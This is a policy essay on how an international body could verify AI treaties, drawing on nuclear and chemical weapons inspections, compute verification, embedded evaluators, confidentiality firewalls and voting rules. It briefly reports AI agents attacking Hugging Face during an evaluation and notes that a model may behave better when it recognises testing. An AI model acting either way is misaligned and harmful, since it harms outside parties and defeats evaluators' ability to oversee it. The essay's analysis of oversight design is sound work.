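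Managed access works well in nuclear inspections because uranium leaves traces. An inspector who is not allowed to see a machine can wipe a nearby surface, and a laboratory can find particles that show the uranium's enrichment level. Training an AI model also leaves traces, such as electricity use and network traffic, but these mostly show how hard the computers are working. Harack and colleagues report that someone with substantial data on hardware use will struggle to tell what kind of work a data centre is doing, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

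An AI inspectorate could still use managed access for simpler questions. Inspectors might count the chips in racks they picked at random, with the screens off and the customers' names covered. But if they needed to know what the chips had been doing, the host would have to choose between showing them the code and leaving the question unanswered.

### Information barriers

Warhead inspectors face much the same choice. They want to confirm that an object is a nuclear weapon, but a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal how to build one. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector and a small computer sit in a sealed box, and the measurements never leave it. The computer checks them against agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and switches on a green or a red light.

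American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian specialists in 2000, and Britain later developed one with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. No arms control treaty has yet used one to check real warheads, so the experience comes from laboratories and exercises.

The host fears that the box secretly records the measurements, and the inspectors fear that it shows green whatever it measures. They can reduce both worries by designing it together from simple parts and then choosing at random among identical copies. Suppose the host supplies ten boxes, and the inspectors pick one to use and four others to take home and dismantle. If dismantling always exposes a rigged box, the host does best by rigging two of the ten, which gives it about an 11% chance that the inspectors use a rigged box and dismantle only good ones. With twenty boxes, nine of them dismantled, the host's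 best chance falls to about 5%. The host keeps the box that the inspectors used, in case it has stored something.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if inspectors may ask repeatedly. By asking whether a secret number is above a threshold, and changing the threshold each time, they could narrow the number to about a thousandth of its original range with ten questions. The parties therefore need to fix the threshold and the number of questions in advance.

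### Checking a training run without seeing the code

An AI inspectorate could use a similar approach to check a limit on computing power. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and a developer has trained a model with 15 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. The developer wants to prove that the run was under the limit without revealing the model's size, the amount of data or any code.

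The inspectors could start by counting the developer's chips and the hours they ran. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. If the developer's chips averaged 40% of that speed, the run would have taken 625,000 chip-hours, or about 13 days on 2,000 chips. But inspectors who knew only the chip-hours would have to allow for the chips running at full speed, which gives 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit, so they couldn't tell this honest developer from one that had broken the rule. At this efficiency, inspectors counting chip-hours could clear only runs below about 40% of the limit.

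Harack and colleagues describe a finer check that begins with a declaration of all the chips in the data centre, which the inspectors verify by counting. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares this declaration to the itemised lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA in confidence. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists from AI companies.

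While the model trains, devices in the data centre's network record the traffic between the chips as cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from some data. It doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who is later shown the data can use the commitment to confirm that it is the same data. The inspectors receive the commitments, and the traffic stays in the building.

Neither side would trust recorders that the other had built alone. The parties could manufacture them together, and older chip factories could be used if necessary, since a recorder doesn't need the most advanced chips. They could also choose among copies at random, as with the warhead detectors. Both sides would then inspect the data centre and keep monitoring it, so that the developer couldn't route traffic around the recorders.

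After the training run, the developer sends its code, its data and saved copies of the partly trained model to a neutral data centre. The parties build and guard this centre together, and it processes the files without letting any party read them. A program that both sides have reviewed checks the files against the commitments. It then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training, compares the results with the saved copies and calculates the total number of operations. The only output is whether the files were genuine and the run stayed under the limit.

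If the program divided the run into 1,000 stretches and repeated 60 of them, the check would need about 6% of the original computing power. A developer that had falsified 50 stretches would have about a 96% chance of being caught. One that had put all its extra work into a single stretch would escape the sample 94% of the time, but the times on the commitments would show that the stretch had taken suspiciously long. A real check would also have to tolerate small differences, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so a repeated run may not match exactly. A careful developer might hide a little extra work within that tolerance.

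The developer reads the checking program beforehand to make sure that it releases nothing else. The inspectors need proof that the neutral centre ran this program and not another. Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which can certify what program ran on private data.

These methods would not detect a training run on chips the developer never declared. Harack and colleagues would use satellites and intelligence to look for such chips. They also point out that the supply of chips is finite, so each chip inspectors account for leaves fewer for secret work. The treaty would also have to define a training run carefully. Otherwise a developer could split one large run into several small ones, or start from a model someone else had trained.

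The method would make it much harder for a spy to use an inspection to steal ideas, since no inspector reads the code. But it would put many developers' secrets in one place. Anyone who captured the body and could alter the checking program might steal from all of them or wrongly clear a friendly company, so several rival states should review every version of the program. Poorer states may not have the experts to do this and would have to rely on someone else's review.

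### How close the technology is

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort should make this possible. They think the parties might be able to design and install devices outside the AI chips, such as the network recorders, in as little as several months of focused work, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown.

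Building new meters into AI chips would take several years and perhaps the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei. It would also be politically difficult, because nobody can fully check the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's meters weren't also spying devices.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for checking how companies use models after training. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per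 chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but proving one in a thousand at random would add only about 7% to the computing bill. That could help outside evaluators, who currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, and the checking software is free to download. A government with no AI industry could therefore check the proofs itself instead of relying on the word of a possibly captured body. It would still be relying on the software, and Pogorelec notes that the team won't promise that the published protocol, the formal proofs and the running code all match.

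FlashProve doesn't cover training. If proving a training run took the same multiple of the original computing time, which nobody has shown, proving the 13-day run above would take another two and a half years on the same chips. Repeating a random sample of the run looks far more practical.

### Whether a model is dangerous

A compute limit is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. As algorithms improve, a training run under the limit can produce a model that would once have needed far more compute. The neutral data centre could run secret tests on the model and release the scores, but someone would still have to choose the tests and decide which scores were worrying. A model might also behave better if it recognised that it was being tested.

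Some dangers don't show up in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and that some of the worst may arise while a company uses a model internally before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Apollo Research, which itself tests AI models, no test of a final version could have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

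To judge such risks, inspectors would have to question staff, read internal documents and watch how the company makes decisions. This kind of access exposes ideas, and cryptography doesn't offer a substitute for it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some developers already give outsiders a good deal of this access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says this assessment involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, the companies let METR test internal models and decided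 which non-public evidence it could publish, but had no editorial control.

Anthropic went further in September 2026, when its chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By mid-October six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

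Under terms it set itself, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides whether something belongs in one. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures among these categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, but it may not reveal what was removed.

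Under these terms, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the conclusions follow from it. In effect, the evaluators served as a human information barrier, and outsiders could not verify that they were honest.

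Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two plausible reasons for secrecy: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. But the company decides what to remove and has an interest in each decision. An international body could keep the same categories and let a reviewer accepted by both sides settle disputes. It could also copy the chemical weapons rule and require a developer that withholds evidence to offer another way to establish the same point.

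Another weakness is funding. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to provide more embedded evaluators, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation, which could take some of these decisions away from the companies.

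The arrangement is good evidence that a frontier developer can give outsiders extensive access and keep operating, but weaker evidence that one would accept international inspectors. Anthropic chose evaluators it had worked with before, who come from an American nonprofit and do not work for any foreign government. It has not had to admit a team that included a Chinese official, and no Chinese developer is known to have hosted an American evaluator.

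## Information firewalls inside the body

Any data inspectors bring back from a site goes to the body's headquarters, where many more people might see it than were on the inspection team. An information firewall is a set of rules and technical barriers that keeps the data from staff who don't need it and governments that shouldn't have it.

### From receipt to destruction

The OPCW has published its rules in detail. Suppose an inspector returns with a diagram of a chemical plant. Under the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the diagram is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the director-general thinks a leak could damage that state or the treaty. The state normally also chooses among the three levels of protection in the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017).

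| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state or a company | Routine letters, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans, unpublished production methods |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site photographs, process diagrams, customer lists |

If sensitive material has no label, inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected until the state says otherwise. The secretariat needs a state's written consent to lower the classification of anything that state supplied. These rules give governments a lot of control, so the policy also forbids them from using classification to hide a violation.

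Each job description at the OPCW specifies which confidential information the post needs, and rank alone gives no one access. Highly Protected material requires written permission case by case. The secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. States can reject inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex mentions no right to reject an analyst at headquarters, who may see far more files.

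The secretariat logs who opened each item and when, and regularly audits the electronic records. Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires the consent of a second, senior person. Where practical, files carry codes instead of facility names. Documents that inspectors need at only one site can stay locked up there, so headquarters never holds them.

Classification determines how carefully people handle a document, but it doesn't stop other governments from receiving it. The OPCW routinely sends every member the other members' declarations and general reports on inspections, so that each can judge compliance for itself. This should reassure states that can't gather such information themselves, but it also makes some secrets depend on the security of almost 200 governments. An AI body that circulated a list of every data centre's chips would have the same problem.

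The director-general may publish general information about the treaty's implementation, and unclassified facts about a state if that state has agreed to their release. Publishing anything else requires a decision by the member states. Classification lasts indefinitely unless the supplying state sets a limit. The policy sets no general deadline for destroying files, though it requires witnesses and records when staff destroy them. An AI body could improve on this by setting a deletion date when it receives a file, since it will rarely need a developer's training code after checking the training run.

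The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and generally forbids it to pass on what it learns. The agency may share information with the Board of Governors and with staff who need it for their work, but only as much as the agency's duties require. A state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending the designs to Vienna.

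The agency's confidential reports often reach journalists. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) described a report on Iran the same day the IAEA sent it to member states. Grossi said such leaks frustrated him, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023). Iran blames American and European pressure on the agency, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), but so many delegations receive the reports that outsiders can't tell who leaked them.

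A body could trace some leaks by giving each government a slightly different copy of a report. Two possible wordings in each of eight places would make 256 distinct versions, enough for every UN member. A careful leaker could still avoid being traced by paraphrasing the report, or by comparing copies with another government and removing the differences.

### Sanctions and immunity

The OPCW's director-general must investigate whenever a member state alleges a leak. He can discipline current staff under the staff rules. Former staff face a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again or the loss of entitlements such as money from its provident fund. None of these penalties would deter someone if a rival AI company offered them millions of dollars.

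Prosecution would be a stronger deterrent, but OPCW staff have immunity for their official acts. Inspectors need this protection because a government with something to hide could otherwise arrest them on invented charges. The director-general may waive immunity after a serious leak, once an investigation has shown who was responsible and that the leak caused damage. A state with jurisdiction must then be willing to prosecute and have a law that covers the offence. If the culprit has moved to a country outside the treaty, the OPCW can only encourage that country to act.

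The director-general controls both the investigation and the waiver, even if he is the suspect. A state that rejects his findings can go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. Its members may hold no other office in the organisation. The commission tries to mediate, and its recommendations aren't binding unless two states in a dispute agree beforehand to accept its ruling.

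The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a secret can't rely on the organisation for compensation. AI developers would probably want a compensation fund, since one training method could be worth more than the inspectorate's annual budget. An AI treaty could also require every member to make such leaks a crime, and let an outside panel waive staff immunity, including the director's. But the panel would need protection from capture too, because a hostile majority could use the threat of prosecution to intimidate honest inspectors.

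### Intelligence supplied by governments

Governments also give inspectorates secret information. The IAEA invites them to do so under its statute, and the need became obvious in 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the agency's routine inspections. Inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss a secret nuclear plant or data centre unless somebody tells them where to look.

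The IAEA tries to check tips against satellite images, trade records, other governments' information and its own samples. In early 2003, for example, it examined documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and its director told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

Israel's information about Iran has held up better on at least one point. After Israel publicly identified a warehouse in Turquzabad in 2018, IAEA inspectors took samples there and found uranium particles. In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the agency circulated in June 2025, Iran argued that information from a hostile intelligence service had biased the agency's assessment, but it didn't deny that the particles were there and blamed sabotage for them. The samples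 are therefore much stronger evidence than the tip that led to them. Iran also complained, more reasonably, that the agency had published several claims without first raising them with Iran. An accused state can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, though showing it the evidence may expose the source.

The director's attitude also matters. The Jerusalem Post reports that Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, received documents from Israel's Mossad in 2018 but responded much more passively than Grossi did after taking over in late 2019.

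A government can skew inspections without lying or bribing an inspector if it passes on only the accurate tips that suit it. Suppose two countries have 100 data centres each, and ten in each country break the rules. Inspectors who visit ten at random in each country should find about one violation in each. A foreign intelligence service then sends them ten tips about one of the countries, and eight prove correct. The inspectors now find about eight violations there and one in the other country, although both countries have the same number of violations.

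Refusing all tips would prevent this, but it would also protect anyone with a secret data centre. Keeping some inspections random and reporting their results separately would be better. In the example, the random visits would on average show the same rate of violations in both countries, though with only ten visits to each, it might take years to be confident. The body could also publish how many tips it had received about each country without naming who sent them. The one-way flow of intelligence that a UN panel recommended after UNSCOM would help keep inspectors from spying, but it would not stop governments from choosing where inspectors look.

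### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

On 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iranian media reported that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA secretly passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. The claim came from an unnamed Iranian intelligence source. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* repeats it, along with a claim that the agency had disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. According to Singh's *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (2025), an Iranian consul alleged in July that leaks by IAEA personnel, including addresses, had enabled Israel to kill 16 scientists and researchers.

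The first documents Iran released were much weaker than these accusations. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* describes them as mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency. Iran International reports that one was allegedly a 2016 letter in which the envoy asked Grossi for a meeting. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and didn't become head of the IAEA until 2019. A request from one ambassador to meet another is not evidence that anyone leaked secrets.

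Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that in September Iran released more material, including photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, and alleged that Israel had spied on the IAEA. If the allegation is true, Israel might have obtained Iranian letters without help from anyone at the agency. The IAEA had also accused Iran of collecting and analysing confidential agency documents, which Iran called slander.

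Grossi's public comments did little to settle the matter. The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site* reports that he said the captured files seemed to concern Israel's Soreq research centre. When the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* accused him of ties to Mossad and said he should be sentenced to death, he did not respond directly, The Jerusalem Post reported. In November 2026, Iran's nuclear chief again accused Grossi of passing on information, and Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) says the agency did not immediately respond.

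A firmer denial would have been hard to prove. The denial alone would not have been convincing, because an agency that was leaking would have issued one too. To support it, the IAEA would have had to show its access records to someone Iran trusted, and those records might contain other states' secrets.

Iran's law suspending cooperation with the IAEA took effect on 2 July 2025, but the agency had already decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2025). Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks as reasons for the law. The bombing would probably have stopped inspections even if Iran had never accused anyone of leaking. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran abandoned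 the agreement in November. A year later, the IAEA still could not verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium.

In September 2026 Iran said that earlier leaks from the IAEA had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear facilities, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). The Associated Press reports that Iran also wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. That is far more than an inspector is likely to earn in a career, so Iran has a reason to worry about leaks even if all its past accusations are false.

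More openness might not have kept the inspectors in Iran, whose government had other reasons to exclude them. But when outsiders can't inspect a firewall, an honest body has no good way to clear its name. An AI body could let independent auditors examine its access records and let each state see, after a delay, who had opened that state's files. Without the delay, a state could tell which sites the inspectors were investigating. The body could also publish a daily cryptographic commitment to its records so that auditors could detect later changes. Auditors could then check whether an unauthorised employee had opened a particular letter. They still couldn't rule out that an authorised reader had described it to someone, or that a hacker had bypassed the records altogether.

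### Why AI secrets are harder to keep

If the body kept a copy of a model's weights, the files would be too large for any inspector to memorise but would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief could run the model on rented chips. Some valuable files are much smaller, such as a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

The body would also have its own secrets. Harack and colleagues list transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices for verification. A developer that obtained the test questions could train its model to pass the tests without making the model safer. The firewall therefore has to keep the body's secrets from the companies it inspects, as well as keep those companies' secrets from one another.

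Strict need-to-know rules are harder to follow when few people have the right skills. Drawing inspection teams at random makes them hard to rig, but it also spreads secrets among the staff. If the body has 60 inspectors and draws a new team of eight for each inspection, about 31 inspectors will have seen inside a given developer after five inspections. The body could limit this by dividing the inspectors into three groups of 20 and assigning each developer to one group. But if a captor got all six disloyal inspectors from the earlier example into the same group, the chance of a disloyal majority on a team drawn from that group would rise from 0.006% to 1.8%. Assigning inspectors to groups by lot would make it very unlikely that all six ended up together.

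Some of these inspectors will later work for AI companies. The OPCW's staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the annex forbids disclosure even after that. Five years is a long time in AI, so the length of such an agreement matters less than whether anyone can enforce it. A former inspector could help a new employer without copying a file, by advising colleagues against an approach he had seen fail elsewhere, and no access log would reveal it. Cooling-off periods can delay inspectors' moves to AI companies until their knowledge is less valuable.

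Hackers can also steal secrets without recruiting anyone. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. In 2012 hackers published the contact details of experts who had worked with the IAEA, which said the data came from an old server it had already shut down. AI agents can now do much of the work needed to find and exploit security weaknesses, so an AI inspectorate should expect more frequent attacks, including from agents built by the companies it inspects.

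The inspectorate would probably want to use AI to search its files and detect intruders. If it sent those files to a commercial model, the model's developer might gain access to its rivals' secrets. The inspectorate could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own isolated computers, though that model might be less capable and could have its own flaws.

### Keeping fewer secrets

The body can protect a secret most reliably by not holding it. It could test models on the developer's premises or in a neutral data centre, and keep no weights at headquarters. The nuclear and chemical rules that let sensitive documents stay with the state provide a precedent. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties may have to cover even secret military uses of AI, so they look for checks that don't require inspectors to read the underlying data. After such checks, the body could delete the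 working files and keep the cryptographic commitments, which would be of little use to a thief.

A neutral data centre would still be a tempting target while it processed several developers' models. It could handle one model at a time and erase its memory before loading the next. If it had to keep a file during a dispute, it could encrypt the file and divide the key into five shares, each held by a different state. Any three states could combine their shares to read the file, but two could learn nothing from theirs. Any three could also block an investigation by refusing to help. Requiring all five shares would protect the file better, but it would let a single state block the investigation.

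Frontier states would probably welcome a body that kept so little. Other states would have less reason to, because a body that deletes files also deletes evidence. If they later suspected that inspectors had wrongly cleared an American or Chinese developer, a commitment could show whether a file was the original, but only if somebody still had the file. The treaty could therefore require developers to keep their original files under the body's seal for several years and produce them if enough member states asked for another check. A developer that broke the seal or lost the files would have to explain why, and the governing council could treat a poor explanation as a violation in itself.

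## Voting rules for inspections and sensitive findings

Inspectors gather the evidence, but governments usually decide what to do about it. They vote in a governing council on whether to send a team, let it continue, or declare that a state has broken the rules. Someone trying to capture the body who can't influence the inspectors or get at their files may still succeed by controlling enough votes, and the voting rule determines how many are enough.

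### The trade-off behind every threshold

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes if more than half the votes favour it. A supermajority requires a larger share, typically two thirds or three quarters. Consensus means nobody objects, so a state that stays silent does not block a decision. A veto lets a particular member stop a decision whatever the others want. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually according to their money, trade or use of a shared service.

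Under a double majority, a proposal must pass two tests. Most EU laws proposed by the European Commission, for example, need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that draws partly on conversations with language models. If a proposal fails only the population test, at least four states must oppose it to block it, so the three largest can't block it alone.

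Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, call all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while protecting every member's legitimate interests. A stricter rule lowers the risk that other states will outvote a member and harm it, but decisions take more time and effort because more governments have to agree. Dougherty et al. trace this idea to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which Buchanan and Tullock looked for the threshold that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of deciding. They thought unanimity would be best if bargaining took no time or effort.

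That conclusion suits a club deciding on a shared project better than an inspectorate. Unanimity protects each member from council decisions it opposes, but it also lets a state block a true finding against itself and leave other states in danger.

The blocking minority is the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision. If a council has n members and a proposal needs q votes to pass, the blocking minority is n − q + 1. In a council of two, such as the American and Chinese council that Scher and colleagues propose, any majority needs both votes, so either member can block a decision.

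### A council of 24

Suppose an AI body's council has 24 member states. Bloc A has 7 seats, bloc B has 6, and the other 11 states belong to neither. The states in each bloc vote together. Voting thresholds are shares of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

| Rule | Votes needed | Blocking minority | Unaligned states A needs to block | Unaligned states B needs to block |
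|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 13 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Two thirds | 16 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Three quarters | 18 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

With a three-quarters threshold, a finding needs 18 votes. A and the unaligned states have exactly 18, so B can't block a finding against itself alone. B and the unaligned states have only 17, so A can block a finding against any of its members. Because this protection depends on a single seat, the blocs would have good reason to fight over who gets that seat.

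A simple majority creates a different problem, because A and B together have 13 votes and can pass anything over the objections of all 11 other states. If the United States led one bloc and China the other, non-frontier states would have to hope that the two never made a deal at their expense.

A stricter threshold prevents some false findings against innocent states, but it also blocks some correct findings against guilty ones. The table shows how often a finding would pass if the accused state's bloc always voted against it, the rival bloc always voted for it, and each unaligned state judged the evidence independently and was right 80% of the time.

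| Rule | Guilty member of A | Innocent member of A | Guilty member of B | Innocent member of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 95% | 0.2% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Two thirds | 32% | 0.0001% | 62% | 0.002% |
| Three quarters | never | never | 9% | almost never |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds reduces the risk of a false finding against A from about one in 500 to about one in a million. But it also reduces the chance of a true finding from 95% to 32%, which seems a bad trade. This result depends heavily on the unaligned states voting independently. If B could pressure seven of them into voting with it, it could secure a finding against any state under a simple majority.

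### Two majorities instead of one

A double majority can make the council's decisions less dependent on the sizes of the blocs, but the founders have to choose carefully which groups must each provide a majority. If a finding needed a majority within each bloc and among the unaligned states, four members of A or three members of B could stop it, so either bloc could veto a finding against its own side.

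Voting groups work better when they cut across the blocs. For example, the founders could divide the council into eight states with large AI industries and 16 others, and require a majority in both groups for a finding.

| Group | Bloc A | Bloc B | Unaligned | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI industry (8) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Other states (16) | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

B and the unaligned states can now pass a finding against A, with five votes in the first group and 12 in the second. A and the unaligned states can pass one against B, with five and 13 votes respectively. The two blocs together can no longer control the council, because they have only seven votes in the second group and need nine.

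The first group is the weak point. Either bloc needs both of the group's unaligned members to pass a finding against the other, so anyone who wins over one of those two governments can block any such finding. Under a plain two-thirds rule, A would have had to win over any two of eleven governments. Enlarging the first group would help, if enough countries had large AI industries to fill it.

### Who has to win the vote

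The effect of a voting threshold depends on what happens if nobody reaches it. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty argued about this for a long time, according to *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the treaty. Some states wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead only if the council voted in favour, and some of these states wanted to require a two-thirds majority.

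Challenge inspections under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention follow a "red light" procedure, meaning they go ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop them. Stopping one requires a three-quarters majority of all council members (31 of 41) within 12 hours of receiving the request. Those members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calculates that a request survives if 11 council members do not vote against it. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state can vote, so if both sit on the council, only nine other states need to refuse to vote against the request.

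The test ban treaty has a green-light rule, meaning that an inspection goes ahead only if the council approves it. Approval requires 30 of the council's 51 votes within 96 hours, which is less than the two-thirds majority the rule's supporters wanted. Any 22 members can therefore prevent an inspection by abstaining, which is less embarrassing than voting against it.

The two defaults have very different effects on the council of 24. Under the chemical weapons rule, stopping an inspection takes 18 votes, and the inspected state can't vote. If a member of B requests an inspection in a country that belongs to A, A has six votes left, and even with all 11 unaligned states it reaches only 17. If a member of A requests an inspection in B, B and the unaligned states can reach at most 16. Both inspections therefore go ahead without support from any unaligned state.

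Applying the test ban treaty's voting threshold here would require 15 of 24 votes to approve an inspection. That treaty also lets the two states involved join the discussion but not vote. A request from a member of B would therefore start with the bloc's other five votes and need ten of the 11 unaligned states. A request from a member of A would need nine. B's request to inspect a violator in A could fail if two nervous unaligned governments abstained.

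The chemical weapons default makes it easy to investigate an ally of a great power, but it also makes harassment easy. B could request inspections of A's developers every month, and each visit would be another opportunity to spy. The treaties allow penalties afterwards to deter this. The OPCW's council can consider making an abusive requester bear some of the cost. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets its council suspend a state's right to request inspections, or even to serve on the council. Frontier states would probably also want a limit on how many inspections they must accept in a year.

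Speed matters more for AI inspections than for inspections under either treaty. Under the test ban rules, the accused state hears of the request within six hours and has 72 hours to explain itself, while the inspectors have up to six days to arrive. That delay may let an innocent state clear up a misunderstanding, and the radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion remain in the meantime. But an AI developer could delete a great many files in six days. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors can reach the border with as little as 12 hours' warning, though arguments about the boundary of the site may then take several days.

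The test ban treaty changes the default as the inspection goes on.

| Decision | If the council does nothing | Votes needed to change that, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | It doesn't start | 30 |
| Continue after the first progress report, due within 25 days | It continues | 26 |
| Drill for samples | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | It ends | 26 |
| End early on the inspectors' recommendation | It ends | 34 |

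An AI body could adopt much of this design. Visits could continue automatically, while more intrusive steps, such as questioning the staff who design training methods, could need the council's approval. The rule in the last row deserves more suspicion, because a captor who controlled the inspection team could have it recommend going home early, and 34 governments would have to object to keep it there.

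Founders can set a default for findings as well as inspections. At the World Trade Organization, a panel's ruling in a dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, including the state that won. Under the same rule in a council of 24, a state found guilty would need all 24 votes to reject the finding. A state can still obstruct the process in other ways. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which it could do alone because they required consensus. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new cases, so a losing state could avoid a final ruling by appealing to it.

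### The inspection nobody requests

States have not used the challenge inspection, despite its strong default, or requested the Chemical Weapons Convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use. Instead they have asked for improvised missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

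Syria shows why governments hesitate to request challenge inspections. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. One was the Barzah research centre, where OPCW inspectors had found nothing suspicious the previous November. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead, because if they knew enough to choose targets, they could surely have told inspectors where to look.

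But a request has to include the information that led to the suspicion, and that may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. Greengarden reports that this may be why the United States never followed up its accusation in 2000 that Iran was making chemical weapons. A government that requests an inspection also has to consider that if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect would claim they had proved its innocence, even if it had moved the evidence.

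The accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden suggests that several states could share this risk by making the original request together, and expects the council to stop any retaliatory request as frivolous. That expectation seems too hopeful, because stopping a request would take 31 of 41 votes. The threshold that makes it hard for Syria's allies to block an honest request would also make it hard to block a retaliatory request by Syria.

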